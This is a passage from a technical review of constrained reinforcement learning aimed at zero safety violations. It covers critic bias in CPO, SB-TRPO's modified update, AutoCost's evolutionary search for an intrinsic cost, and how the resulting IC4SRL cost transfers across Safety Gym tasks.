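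$$\hat Q_c(\hat\pi) \le \hat Q_c(\pi) \le Q_c(\pi) \le Q_c(\hat\pi).$$

The outer inequalities hold because each policy does at least as well as the other on the measure that was used to guide it. The middle one assumes that the critic does not overestimate the cost of $\pi$. If it does, the conclusion may not hold. The argument also assumes that a policy always takes the same action in a given state. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian instead use random policies and usually fit their critics to the costs those policies incur, so measurements are better evidence than the derivation for these algorithms.

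Gao and colleagues measured the bias in CPO and in PID Lagrangian, a variant that also adjusts $\lambda$ according to how fast the cost is changing. They compared the critic's estimates for various states during training with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both algorithms' critics consistently underestimated the cost by a considerable margin in several environments.

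A critic that underestimates cost can make a rewarding but dangerous action appear to be within the cost limit. How much this contributes to violations at a limit of zero is less clear, since most of the experiments used a limit of 25. Raising every estimate by the same amount isn't a reliable fix, because it doesn't help the learner identify which states are dangerous. In tests of the MICE method, replacing its intrinsic cost with a constant of 5 led to more violations than replacing it with a constant of 3.

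Underestimation can't be the only cause, because Wagner and colleagues trained agents without any cost critic and those agents still committed violations.

### Keeping the cost and changing the learner

Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) leaves the task's cost function alone and changes how the learner responds to it. It is mainly meant to fix a problem with CPO, which ignores reward whenever it can't find a nearby policy within the cost limit. This happens often when the limit is zero, and it can teach the agent to avoid a whole region instead of moving through it safely.

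Wagner and colleagues use a two-state example to prove that CPO can get stuck below the best possible reward when no cost is allowed. From the starting state, the agent can choose whether to enter a second state, where one action is safe and the other can incur a cost. The best policy always enters and then always acts safely. But as long as the agent has any chance of taking the unsafe action, entering more often raises the expected cost, so CPO never increases the probability of entering. If the agent initially enters half the time, its reward can never exceed half of the best possible.

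SB-TRPO demands less of each update. It works out the largest cost reduction available within the trust region and requires only a fraction $\beta$ of it:

$$J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big),$$

where $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost of any policy in the region. Suppose the current cost is 8 and the lowest within reach is 4. With $\beta = 1$ the update must bring the cost down to 4, as in CPO's cost-only step. With $\beta = 0.75$, the value used in the main experiments, it need only reach 5, and the learner can use the remaining freedom to improve reward.

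The practical algorithm calculates one step that is best for reward and another that is best for cost, then mixes them, using the smallest share of the cost step that achieves the required cost reduction. For example, if the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 4, reducing the cost by 3 requires 20% of the reward step and 80% of the cost step, since $0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 4 = -3$.

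For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates approach the lowest possible cost. If $\beta$ is below 1, they also approach the highest reward available at that cost. The practical version has no such guarantee, because it relies on gradients estimated from batches.

SB-TRPO was tested against ten other algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with the cost limit set to zero for all ten. The Goal and Push tasks used level 2, the setting with the most hazards. In the Velocity tasks, simulated hopping and swimming robots must move forward without breaking a speed limit. Each entry below gives the percentage of episodes with no violation, followed by the "safe reward", which is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

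| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 86%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 |
| Point Push | 79%, 0.33 | 59%, −0.29 | 77%, −1.2 |
| Car Push | 71%, 0.38 | 65%, −0.13 | 93%, −1.3 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 47%, 1.3 | 86%, −1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 45%, 1.2 | 82%, −0.73 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 58%, 510 | 100%, 880 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98%, 48 | 57%, 18 | 99%, −3.8 |

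CPO was often safer than SB-TRPO, but mostly because it did little of the task. In videos of Car Goal, CPO's robot kept away from the area containing the goals and hazards. SB-TRPO's robot steered slowly around obstacles and reached goals, but it still committed a violation in about a third of episodes.

Those violations went beyond brief contact with the edge of a hazard. SB-TRPO's average cost on Point Goal was 18 per episode. Since 68% of episodes had zero cost, the other 32% must have averaged roughly 56. PPO-Lagrangian, whose limit was set to zero, averaged 42 on the same task, well above even the customary limit of 25.

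Changing $\beta$ did not remove the conflict between reward and safety. As Wagner and colleagues raised it from 0.6 to 0.9, the share of safe episodes rose and reward fell along a nearly straight line. Adding learned critics at $\beta = 0.75$ cut the share of safe episodes on Point Goal from 68% to 51% but raised the safe reward from 1.6 to 5.0. When $\beta$ was 0.8, the version with critics had 69% safe episodes and a safe reward of 1.7. The critics apparently mainly shifted the balance between reward and safety, and a small change in $\beta$ could shift it back.

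Better tuning of the other algorithms might have narrowed SB-TRPO's lead in this comparison. Wagner and colleagues chose $\beta$ after trying several values, but kept the other algorithms' default settings apart from the cost limit. In Tomilin and colleagues' version of Point Push, reducing the maximum size of PPO's policy changes was enough to raise PPO-Lagrangian's reward from somewhere between 25 and 34 to about 81.

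Liu, Mohit and Easwaran (2026), in *CAPO*, change a different part of the update. When the cost is over its limit, their algorithm reduces it. Otherwise it calculates a step that improves reward and predicts whether that step would break the constraint, using

$$J_c(\theta + \Delta) \approx J_c(\theta) + g_c^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H_c\,\Delta,$$

where $\theta$ are the policy's parameters, $\Delta$ is the proposed change, $g_c$ is the gradient of the cost and $H_c$ describes its curvature. If the predicted cost is too high, the algorithm changes the step's direction.

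In principle, this addresses the problem at zero cost, because the curvature may be nonzero even where the gradient vanishes. But if a batch contained no violations, a curvature estimate based only on that batch's costs would also be zero. Liu and colleagues report better reward and safety in a short conference abstract, but give no figures. Their method also reshapes the cost and adds to the reward, so we can't tell how much of the reported improvement comes from changing the learner.

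### Is the cost function the key?

He and colleagues conclude that a proper cost function is the key to policies with zero violations. Their main evidence is that both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian stopped violating constraints on most tasks once they trained with the cost that AutoCost found. Changing the cost can therefore be enough to prevent violations, at least on those tasks.

An intrinsic cost isn't always necessary to reach zero violations. In experiments by He and colleagues, CPO reached zero violations with the original cost and a limit of −1.0, though with poor reward. In Wagner and colleagues' experiments on Hopper Velocity, CPO had no measured violations and earned a safe reward of 880, with no intrinsic cost and an ordinary limit of zero. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that a better cost signal may be needed to get both zero violations and useful reward on navigation tasks,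 where violations depend on small differences in position.

The SB-TRPO results give that claim some indirect support. Wagner and colleagues changed the update and removed the cost critic, yet violations remained common on Goal and Push. They suspect that sparse costs and noisy gradient estimates limit all the algorithms they tested, since the cost gives little information about near misses. A dense cost would supply some of that information and leave fewer batches without any cost. But Wagner and colleagues didn't test a dense cost, and He and colleagues didn't test SB-TRPO. The two groups also used tasks with different hazards and measured cost differently, so their results can't show which change helps more.

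Some violations may also occur because the agent hasn't finished training. On a button-pressing task, SB-TRPO was still gaining reward and reducing cost after Wagner and colleagues extended training by 125%.

As of 2026, results on Safety-Gymnasium depend strongly on the task. Several algorithms come close to zero violations on the Velocity and Circle tasks, but on the two level 2 Goal tasks, all eleven algorithms in Wagner and colleagues' comparison had average costs of at least 8.5 per episode. Much current work doesn't attempt a limit of zero. Tomilin and colleagues found that even with the looser limit of 25, none of the seven safe learning methods they evaluated was best across all tasks.

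Having few training runs makes close comparisons even harder. Tomilin and colleagues found that with five runs per algorithm, the number Wagner and colleagues used, the 95% confidence interval extended about 22% either side of the average score. This makes the ranking of similar algorithms uncertain, but it doesn't cast doubt on the remaining violations. Wagner and colleagues recommend using SB-TRPO with additional safeguards when an agent is deployed.

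## How does a search for a cost function work?

AutoCost searches for a cost function by training agents with many candidate intrinsic costs, measuring how much extrinsic cost those agents still incur, and altering the best candidates to make new ones. The inner loop trains agents under one fixed candidate, and the outer loop searches over candidates.

### One optimisation inside another

He and colleagues state the task as a bi-level problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another:

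$$\min_\theta \; J_{ex}(\pi^*_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi^*_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_\theta} J_r(\pi), \qquad \Pi_\theta = \{\pi : J^{\theta}_{ex+in}(\pi) \le d\}.$$

In the formula, the parameters $\theta$ define one intrinsic cost function. $J^{\theta}_{ex+in}(\pi)$ is the expected total of the extrinsic and intrinsic costs when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $\Pi_\theta$ is the set of policies that keep this total within the limit $d$. The $\arg\max$ selects the policy in that set with the highest expected reward, $J_r$, and this policy is called $\pi^*_\theta$. The outer loop searches for the $\theta$ that minimizes this policy's expected extrinsic cost, $J_{ex}(\pi^*_\theta)$.

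The intrinsic cost therefore affects training but is not included in the score. Suppose one candidate assigns zero intrinsic cost everywhere, and its agent incurs an extrinsic cost of 0.5 per episode. Another candidate assigns a cost to going near hazards, and its agent incurs an intrinsic cost of 30 per episode but no extrinsic cost. If the outer loop scored the sum of the two costs, the first candidate would win, 0.5 to 30, although its agent is the unsafe one. Such a search would tend towards intrinsic costs of zero, which is where the designer started. He and colleagues score only the extrinsic cost because that is what they want to eliminate.

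They set $d$ to zero, which would make the outer loop unnecessary if the learner were perfect. Any policy that meets a zero limit on the sum of extrinsic and intrinsic costs also has zero extrinsic cost, so every $\theta$ that leaves at least one feasible policy would get the same perfect score, including one whose intrinsic cost is zero everywhere. The search is useful only because real learners don't find $\pi^*_\theta$. The outer loop scores the policy that CPO or PPO-Lagrangian has reached by the end of training, so a good cost function is one that leads those algorithms to a safe policy.

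Sorg, Singh and Lewis make the corresponding argument for rewards in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They claim that a well-designed internal reward, different from the designer's measure of success, can improve the performance of an agent with limited computing power. The internal reward helps by compensating for the agent's limits, so its advantage depends on which agent does the learning.

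### From evolved rewards to evolved costs

Researchers evolved rewards on real robots well before anyone applied the idea to costs. Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, put three small wheeled robots called Cyber Rodents in a 6 by 5 metre enclosure with battery packs and four obstacles. Fixed extrinsic rewards covered collisions, recharging from the batteries and "mating", in which two robots used infrared to exchange the software equivalent of genes, which carried their intrinsic rewards. Over time the colony evolved rewards for seeing battery packs and other robots, which encouraged the robots to approach them. In one setting, all three robots had learned to forage after about 130 minutes.

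The robots' learning algorithm was already a constrained one, but it maximised intrinsic reward, whereas AutoCost maximises the task reward and puts the intrinsic term inside the constraint. Uchibe and Doya, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, describe an agent that maximises its average intrinsic reward while keeping each average extrinsic reward above a threshold. They tested it on a simulated arm that received intrinsic reward for being close to any of four objects, one of which it was supposed to avoid. The arm touched all four without constraints, but with the thresholds at zero it learned to avoid the harmful object after about 1,000 episodes. When they raised one threshold to 0.5, the arm gradually came to touch only the object that gave a positive extrinsic reward.

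Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gave the search for a reward a general definition:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[F(h)\big].$$

Here $E$ is an environment drawn at random from some collection, $h$ is the whole history of an agent that learns there with reward function $r$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness, a separate measure of how well that history went. The agent learns from $r$, not from $F$. The search over reward functions contains a second search, which is the agent's own learning.

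Singh and colleagues used a 6 by 6 grid with two boxes in random corners. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate on the next step. Fitness was the number of meals. They tried 54,000 reward functions by near-exhaustive search. The best one rewarded eating, but it also gave a hungry agent a higher reward when a box was half open, just before a possible meal. In one version of the task, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps. An agent with the best reward function spent that time opening boxes anyway, so it was ready when the food appeared.

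Rewarding the agent when a box was half open taught it a habit that led to food, even though a half-open box did not itself feed the agent. Similarly, an intrinsic cost that penalizes an agent for being close to a hazard teaches it a habit that helps it avoid harm.

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) introduced a method that can change the reward without first finishing a training run. After each batch of experience, the method updates the policy to earn more extrinsic plus intrinsic reward. It then uses gradients to update the intrinsic reward so that further policy updates will earn more extrinsic reward alone. The intrinsic reward improved performance on most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks tested.

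AutoRL, the system described in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019), searches for good weights for the terms in a reward function. It completes a full training run with each set of weights and scores the resulting agent on a plain objective such as distance travelled. It trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time. To choose which weights to try next, it uses Gaussian process bandits, a statistical method that makes predictions from earlier results, rather than mutation, as the paper's title might suggest. On the hardest task, in which a simulated humanoid had to travel as far as possible, this search beat tuning the learning algorithm's own settings by 489% with one algorithm and by 64% with another.

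An evolutionary search can also change the agents themselves. *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli, 2022) mutates policies and uses the unsafe states an agent has visited to look for safer actions. This search produces a safer policy for one task, whereas AutoCost produces a cost function that a designer can reuse to train other agents.

### The function that AutoCost searches for

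AutoCost's intrinsic cost is a small neural network. Its inputs are eight lidar readings that register hazards around the robot. Each of four hidden units combines the eight readings with its own set of weights, and a single output unit combines the results. The number of adjustable parameters is

$$\underbrace{8 \times 4}_{\text{input weights}} + \underbrace{4}_{\text{hidden biases}} + \underbrace{4}_{\text{output weights}} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{output bias}} = 41.$$

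This matches the total that He and colleagues report. Their appendix lists five hidden units instead of the four in the main text, but five would give 51 parameters, so four must be right.

Even 41 parameters are far too many for an exhaustive search like the one Singh and colleagues used. With just two possible values for each parameter, there would be $2^{41}$ candidates, or about 2.2 trillion, and each would need its own training runs. For this reason, He and colleagues kept the network small and left out every sensor unrelated to the constraint.

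The network's last operation is a sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An input of −6 gives a cost of about 0.0025, an input of 0 gives 0.5, and an input of 3 gives about 0.95. The sigmoid keeps the intrinsic cost from being negative, which closes the loophole in the signed distance cost.

A sigmoid also never reaches zero. Even a cost of 0.0025 per step adds up to 2.5 over an episode of 1,000 steps. If the constraint is taken literally, no policy can keep the sum at or below zero, so the set $\Pi_\theta$ is empty for every candidate and $\pi^*_\theta$ doesn't exist. He and colleagues found that, with the cost they eventually selected, neither learner could bring the sum down to zero, although the extrinsic cost fell to zero.

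The unreachable limit may be useful in practice. With the intrinsic cost added, even a batch without violations contains some cost, which the agent can usually reduce by keeping further from hazards. In PPO-Lagrangian, the multiplier $\lambda$ also keeps rising, because the total cost never falls to the limit. Since every episode has the same length, the part of the cost that is the same everywhere doesn't affect which route is best, and the agent responds to how the cost differs from place to place.

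### How the search runs

The search starts with 50 candidates, each a network with random parameters. For each candidate, AutoCost trains a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent on Safety Gym's Goal task, with the Point robot and hazards. Both agents train on the extrinsic cost plus the candidate's intrinsic cost. The candidate stays fixed during training, unlike the memory-based intrinsic cost in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*.

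After training converges, AutoCost scores a candidate by averaging the two agents' extrinsic cost per episode. The score is zero only if neither agent had a violation. Above zero, the average can hide differences between the agents. For example, a candidate that leaves CPO with a cost of 0 and PPO-Lagrangian with 0.40 scores 0.20, so it ranks below a candidate that leaves both at 0.15, even though the second candidate made neither agent safe.

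He et al. use two learning algorithms because their hand-written distance costs had worked better with one than with the other. A cost function that has to work with both is less likely to exploit a quirk of one.

AutoCost then ranks the candidates by score and keeps the best 10%, or five out of 50. The extrinsic cost for hazards depends on how deep the agent is in the hazard, so the ranking reflects more than the number of violations. This distinction no longer matters once candidates reach zero cost.

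AutoCost considers reward only when more than 10% of the candidates have reached zero violations, and then it keeps the ones with the highest reward among those. If twelve of the 50 candidates reach zero, it keeps the five of those twelve with the highest reward. If only three reach zero, it keeps those three and the two with the next lowest cost, regardless of reward. No candidate in the first stage reached zero, so the early selection was based on cost alone.

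This ordering avoids the need to decide how much reward a violation is worth, which is what makes fixed penalties awkward. But at first it doesn't protect against an intrinsic cost that makes the agent stay where it is. Such an agent may have no violations, so it keeps its place in the ranking until enough other candidates also reach zero violations.

The next generation consists of altered copies of the survivors. AutoCost changes them in two ways:

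$$\theta' = \theta + z, \;\; z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \theta' = \theta \cdot z, \;\; z \sim \text{Uniform}[\alpha, \beta].$$

The Gaussian version changes each parameter by a separate random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If a weight is 0.5, a typical change is larger than the weight, so a child can differ a lot from its parent. The scaling version multiplies the parameters by a random factor between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A factor above 1 tends to make the cost change more sharply. For example, doubling the output layer alone turns sigmoid inputs of −2 and 2 into −4 and 4, which moves the costs from 0.12 and 0.88 to about 0.02 and 0.98. A candidate that assigned moderate costs over a wide area could therefore produce a child with a clearer border around each hazard.

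None of these steps requires a formula for how a change in $\theta$ affects the trained policy. The search needs only a score for each candidate, and it can use any constrained learner without modification. However, a candidate's score doesn't show which of its 41 parameters were good, so AutoCost has to train more agents to determine that.

He and colleagues ran seven stages. They then chose the candidate with the highest reward among those that had reached zero violations in any stage, and named it IC4SRL, for "intrinsic cost for safe RL".

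### What the search costs

The whole search took 54.1 hours, compared with 3.8 hours for training on one task. He and colleagues trained the 50 candidates in each stage 25 at a time, so the seven stages needed 14 batches. At 3.8 hours per batch, that would take 53.2 hours, close to the reported total.

The search uses much more computing than you would guess from the waiting time. Seven stages of 50 candidates make 350, and with two learners each, they need 700 training runs. Testing the candidates one after another would take about 1,330 hours, or 55 days, if 3.8 hours covers both of a candidate's learners, and twice that if it covers only one.

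A designer who wants one safe policy for one simulated task might reasonably spend a few days tuning by hand instead. The search makes more sense if the resulting cost function can be reused on other tasks and robots. The search also assumes that violations during training are harmless, which is true in a simulator. On physical robots, 700 training runs would cause an enormous number of collisions before the search finished.

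### Three routes past a hazard

An invented example shows what the two loops can and can't detect. A robot can take one of three routes past a hazard. The short route passes closest to the hazard and earns the most reward, but the robot steers imperfectly, so it sometimes strays into the hazard. Clearance is the distance the robot plans to keep from the hazard's edge.

| Route | Clearance | Return | Episodes with a violation | Chance that 30 episodes show none | Chance that 100 episodes show none |
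|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.1 | 10 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 9 | 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Wide | 0.6 | 7 | 0% | 1 | 1 |

The intrinsic cost, $\max(0,\, \theta - \text{clearance})$, has a single parameter, $\theta$, and is positive whenever the planned clearance is below $\theta$. With a cost limit of zero, a $\theta$ of 0 rules out none of the routes, 0.2 rules out the short one, and 0.5 rules out the short and middle ones. At 0.7, every route has a positive cost, so none is feasible.

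A learner that knew the exact risks would need no intrinsic cost. The zero limit on extrinsic cost already excludes the short and middle routes, so the learner would take the wide one. A real learner must estimate the risks from its own experience, say 30 episodes per route. The chance that 30 episodes on the short route include no violation is $0.98^{30}$, or about 0.55. With $\theta = 0$, the learner will more often than not conclude that the short route is safe and take it for the higher return.

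Raising $\theta$ to 0.2 solves that problem. The short route now has a cost on every trip, whether or not the robot strays, so the learner moves to the middle route. An intrinsic cost turns a rare event that the learner may not encounter into a cost that it incurs every time.

The outer loop still has to choose between values of $\theta$. Suppose that three candidates, 0, 0.2 and 0.5, produce agents on the short, middle and wide routes. If each violation costs 1 and an episode has at most one, the exact extrinsic costs are 0.02, 0.001 and 0, so $\theta = 0.5$ solves the bi-level problem. But the outer loop also has to estimate these costs, say by testing each agent for 100 episodes. The agent on the middle route has no violations in those tests with probability $0.999^{100}$, or about 0.90. It then ties with the agent on the wide route at zero cost, and the rule that He and colleagues used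 for their final choice breaks the tie in favor of the middle route, which has the higher reward, 9 against 7.

With these three agents, the rule picks the middle route about 78% of the time. It picks the wide route about 8% of the time, when both other routes happen to show a violation. In the remaining 13%, the short route happens to show no violation in the test, and the rule picks it for its return of 10. The search usually cuts the violation rate from 2% to 0.1%, but it also usually rejects the only cost function that would have eliminated violations.

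Testing more candidates makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If ten candidates lead to the short route and each gets its own test, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.87^{10}$, or roughly 76%, and any that passes will outrank every safer candidate. AutoCost lowers this chance by using two learners and requiring both to pass. If both take the short route and their tests are independent, a candidate passes with probability $0.13^2$, just under 2%, and the chance that at least one of ten passes falls to about 16%.

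Testing the winner again takes little extra computation and is a useful safeguard, since a candidate that passed by luck will probably fail the next time. He et al. did something similar when they trained new agents with IC4SRL, five for each setting. The middle route's 0.1% risk is harder to catch, because it would take about 3,000 test episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one violation. A designer who needs zero violations could also change the rule, for instance by preferring a larger clearance among candidates that tie, but would then have to decide in advance how much reward to give up for a risk that hasn't appeared in any test.

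### What a person still decides

AutoCost replaces the hand-tuning of 41 numbers, but the designer still makes the decisions around them, such as which inputs to give the network. AutoCost gives the network only the sensor readings that relate to the constraint, so the designer has to know which ones those are. This is easy in Safety Gym, where the hazard lidar detects only hazards, but on a robot with a camera, picking out the hazards could be much of the work.

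The inputs also limit what the cost can express. A function of lidar readings assigns the same cost to a robot standing still near a hazard and to one passing the same spot at full speed, although the fast one is in more danger. Adding speed as a ninth input would take only four more parameters, for a total of 45, but the search can't find a cost that depends on speed unless a designer includes that input.

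The network's form is also a design choice. With four hidden units, it can describe only fairly simple patterns of cost around the robot. More units would allow finer patterns, such as a different margin for a gap between two hazards, but would enlarge the space to search. The sigmoid limits the intrinsic cost to at most 1 per step. A robot 0.1 inside a hazard has an extrinsic cost of 0.1, so the intrinsic cost can easily be the larger part of the sum.

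The score matters most, because the whole search works towards it. AutoCost measures the extrinsic cost of fully trained agents, so violations during training don't affect the score. Faust and colleagues found that the choice of score can strongly affect the outcome. They tried two scores for a simulated humanoid learning to stand up, and neither produced what most people would mean by standing. When the score was the benchmark's standard reward, the humanoid ended up jumping and falling in a loop. When the score was the height it reached, it rose steadily to just above a kneeling position.

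The training task determines which situations can influence the result of the search. Singh and colleagues defined the best reward function as an average over many environments and expected it to capture what those environments had in common. AutoCost searches on a single task with one kind of robot and one kind of obstacle, and only the layout varies. If hazards never appear close to a wall in that task, the way a candidate cost function treats a hazard beside a wall doesn't affect its score.

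Finally, someone has to choose which learners to train and for how long. He et al. acknowledge that constrained algorithms other than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian might need an even more conservative intrinsic cost to reach zero violations. They suggest running AutoCost again for a new algorithm or environment, which would mean repeating the search's computation.

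## What did the evolved cost achieve, and does it carry over?

AutoCost's search used a single setting, the Goal task with hazards and the Point robot. To test whether the winning cost function, IC4SRL, works elsewhere, He and colleagues left its 41 parameters unchanged and used it to train new agents in that setting and five others. In each setting, they trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with and without the added cost, using five random seeds and a cost limit of zero. They also trained ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, for comparison.

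### Results by setting

The table lists what each learner achieved with IC4SRL by the end of training.

| Setting | Changed since the search | CPO with IC4SRL | PPO-Lagrangian with IC4SRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, hazards, Point | Nothing | Zero violation | Zero violation |
| Goal, pillars, Point | Obstacle | Zero violation | Zero violation |
| Push, hazards, Point | Task | Zero violation | Zero violation |
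| Push, pillars, Point | Task and obstacle | Zero violation | Zero violation |
| Goal, hazards, Car | Robot | Zero violation | Zero violation |
| Goal, hazards, Doggo | Robot | Violations remain, no meaningful reward | Zero violation |

In the four Point settings, both learners quickly reached zero violations with IC4SRL but never did without it. He et al. used the same network architectures and training settings with and without it, so the added cost must account for the difference.

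The evolved cost also lowered the reward of both learners. The published paper gives training curves but no table of final values, so the drop is hard to quantify. He and colleagues describe it as a trade-off in which IC4SRL pushes agents towards more conservative behaviour.

On Doggo, the four-legged robot, CPO earned no meaningful reward with or without IC4SRL. He and colleagues conclude that the intrinsic cost can help only where the learner can learn the task. The runs may also have been too short. Safe Policy Optimization, a library of safe learning algorithms, gives 100 million training steps for Doggo and 10 million for the other robots on its *Lagrangian Methods* page. Its *Efficient Commands* page explains that Doggo needs that many to converge. The time axis in He and colleagues' Doggo plots is labeled only up to 8 million. PPO-Lagrangian's zero on Doggo may therefore come from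 a robot that was still learning to walk, and a robot that walks better can also reach more hazards.

Eleven of the twelve combinations of learner and environment reached zero violations, with some loss of reward. The exception was CPO on Doggo. The paper's abstract overstates both results when it says that policies trained with intrinsic costs "in all environments achieve zero constraint violation and comparable performance with baselines". The claim of zero violations is true only if one successful learner per environment is enough, and the claim of comparable performance is hard to reconcile with the paper's own remark that reward fell for both learners.

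The curves also can't distinguish a policy that never enters a hazard from one that does so rarely and slightly. The extrinsic cost of a hazard is the depth of the intrusion, so a policy that goes 0.01 into a hazard for one step in every ten episodes has an average cost of 0.001. That looks the same as zero on the main plot for the original setting, where the cost axis runs to 6. Counting the episodes with any intrusion would show the difference.

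### What stayed the same

Changing hazards to pillars is an easier test than it sounds for a cost function that evolved around hazards, because the network's input is similar in both settings. He and colleagues feed it either the hazard readings or the pillar readings, which are eight numbers in the same format. It receives no information about the box in the Push task or the Car's wheels, so neither can directly affect its output.

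The experiments therefore test whether one way of penalizing proximity suits different tasks and robots. This property is narrower than general transfer, but it is what a designer would want from a reusable cost function. The agent still has to learn from scratch, in every setting, how each robot should avoid the penalty.

Two tasks, two types of obstacle and three robots allow twelve combinations, and He and colleagues tested six. The Car and Doggo robots never had to push a box or avoid a pillar. No test included gremlins, Safety Gym's moving obstacles, which would be harder because a single set of lidar readings doesn't show whether an obstacle is approaching or moving away.

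### Where the cost falls

He and colleagues drew a heatmap of the intrinsic cost that IC4SRL assigns to a robot at each point around a single hazard. The cost is concentrated beside the hazard. A robot starts to incur it shortly before it would enter the hazard, and the cost falls as the robot moves away.

IC4SRL assigns little cost to crossing open ground and a high cost only to the last stretch before a hazard. The hand-written distance costs lacked this property. The clipped version penalized any movement toward a hazard, even from the far side of the arena. He and colleagues call the property local awareness and credit it, together with the denser signal, for the improvement in safety.

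The heatmap varies only the robot's position, so it would not show whether the cost depends on a hazard's direction. The network has separate weights for the eight lidar directions, so it could assign a higher cost to a hazard in front of the robot than to one behind it. The heatmap also can't show how the network treats two hazards close together. The four hidden units combine all eight readings before the final output, so the cost of being between two hazards may not equal the sum of the costs of being near each.

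### Could a wider margin do the same?

If IC4SRL mostly adds a border of extra cost around each hazard, a designer could draw that border by hand. He et al. tried this with PPO-Lagrangian, using margins of 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 3 times. Only the threefold margin reached zero violations, and it earned much less reward than IC4SRL, which also reached zero.

Geometry probably explains part of the difference. If the multiple applies to the hazard's radius, the area to avoid grows with its square:

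| Margin | Area to avoid, relative to the hazard |
|---|---|
| 1.25× | 1.6 |
| 1.5× | 2.3 |
| 1.75× | 3.1 |
| 3× | 9 |

A threefold margin would then put an area nine times the hazard's own off limits. Where hazards are scattered, these circles can overlap and close gaps that a careful robot could drive through.

The table also includes no margins between 1.75 and 3. A margin of 2 or 2.5 might have reached zero violations with considerably more reward. AutoCost had 350 candidates and chose the one with the highest reward among those with zero violations. He and colleagues suggest that this selection step may explain IC4SRL's higher reward. A fairer comparison would select the hand-tuned margin the same way, from many widths. A margin has only one number to tune, so even a fine search would need few training runs.

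He and colleagues make two further arguments for the automated search. Tuning a margin takes human effort, and it requires knowing the hazard's size and the robot's distance from it at every step, which they consider unrealistic. IC4SRL needs only lidar readings. The second argument is weaker in their own experiments, because their extrinsic cost for hazards depends on how deep the robot has gone in, and the simulator needs the hazard's position and size to calculate that. The argument would be stronger for a real robot that only receives a signal when something has gone wrong.

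### Training on the intrinsic cost alone

He and colleagues also trained both learners with IC4SRL alone. Both had far fewer violations than with the extrinsic cost alone, but violations reached zero only when training used the sum of the two costs.

The first part of that result is good evidence for using a signal that starts before the violation. He and colleagues present it as an advantage over "naive indicator cost functions", but their comparison used a cost based on the depth of the intrusion. This makes the finding a little stronger, because a depth cost gives the learner more information than an indicator does.

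The extrinsic cost still mattered, which is harder to explain. A robot 0.05 inside a hazard incurs an extrinsic cost of only 0.05, while the intrinsic cost can approach 1. He and colleagues suspect that the search is responsible. It scored every candidate by how well agents did when they trained on the sum of the two costs, so it did not select for a function that works alone. The shape of the sigmoid may also contribute. It is almost flat near its upper limit, so once a robot is at the edge of a hazard, going deeper hardly raises the intrinsic cost, whereas the extrinsic cost keeps rising.

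### A constraint that no policy can meet

IC4SRL's sigmoid output is never exactly zero, so no policy can meet a limit of zero on the summed cost. That would explain why the summed cost stayed above the limit for both learners in the original setting, while the extrinsic cost quickly fell to zero.

However, this explanation relies on a single sentence in the preprint by He and colleagues, which mentions the sigmoid. The published version does not mention it, and there appears to be no public code to check it against.

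A charge that applies everywhere has the same effect as a lower limit. Let $m$ be the smallest intrinsic cost in any state, and let $h(s) \ge 0$ be the part that varies from place to place, so that $c^{in}(s) = m + h(s)$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, without discounting,

$$J_{ex} + J_h + mT \le 0 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad J_{ex} + J_h \le -mT.$$

Training with IC4SRL at a limit of zero is therefore the same as training with $h$ at a limit of $-mT$. If $m$ were 0.005, a 1,000-step episode would have an effective limit of −5.

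He and colleagues had already tried a limit of −1.0 with the original cost, which stopped CPO's violations but hardly changed PPO-Lagrangian. The tests of IC4SRL changed both the shape of the cost and, in effect, the limit. The shape seems to matter a good deal, since PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations with IC4SRL but not with a limit of −1.0 alone. But the effective limit under IC4SRL may have been much lower than −1.0. A simple control would be to keep IC4SRL and raise the limit to $mT$, which cancels the part of the cost that applies everywhere. If the violations still disappeared, the shape alone would be enough to prevent them.

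### How the learners train anyway

An unreachable limit ought to be a problem for CPO, which lowers cost and ignores reward whenever it finds no step that meets the limit. If that happened at every update, the agent would never learn to reach a goal. CPO doesn't check the real cost of a step, however. Achiam and colleagues replace the cost with a straight-line approximation around the current policy, and within the trust region that approximation can fall by at most $\sqrt{2\delta\, b^\top H^{-1} b}$. Here $b$ is the gradient of the cost, and $H$ describes how quickly the policy's behaviour changes with its parameters. CPO treats the limit as attainable when

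$$J_c(\pi_k) - d \;\le\; \sqrt{2\delta\, b^\top H^{-1} b}.$$

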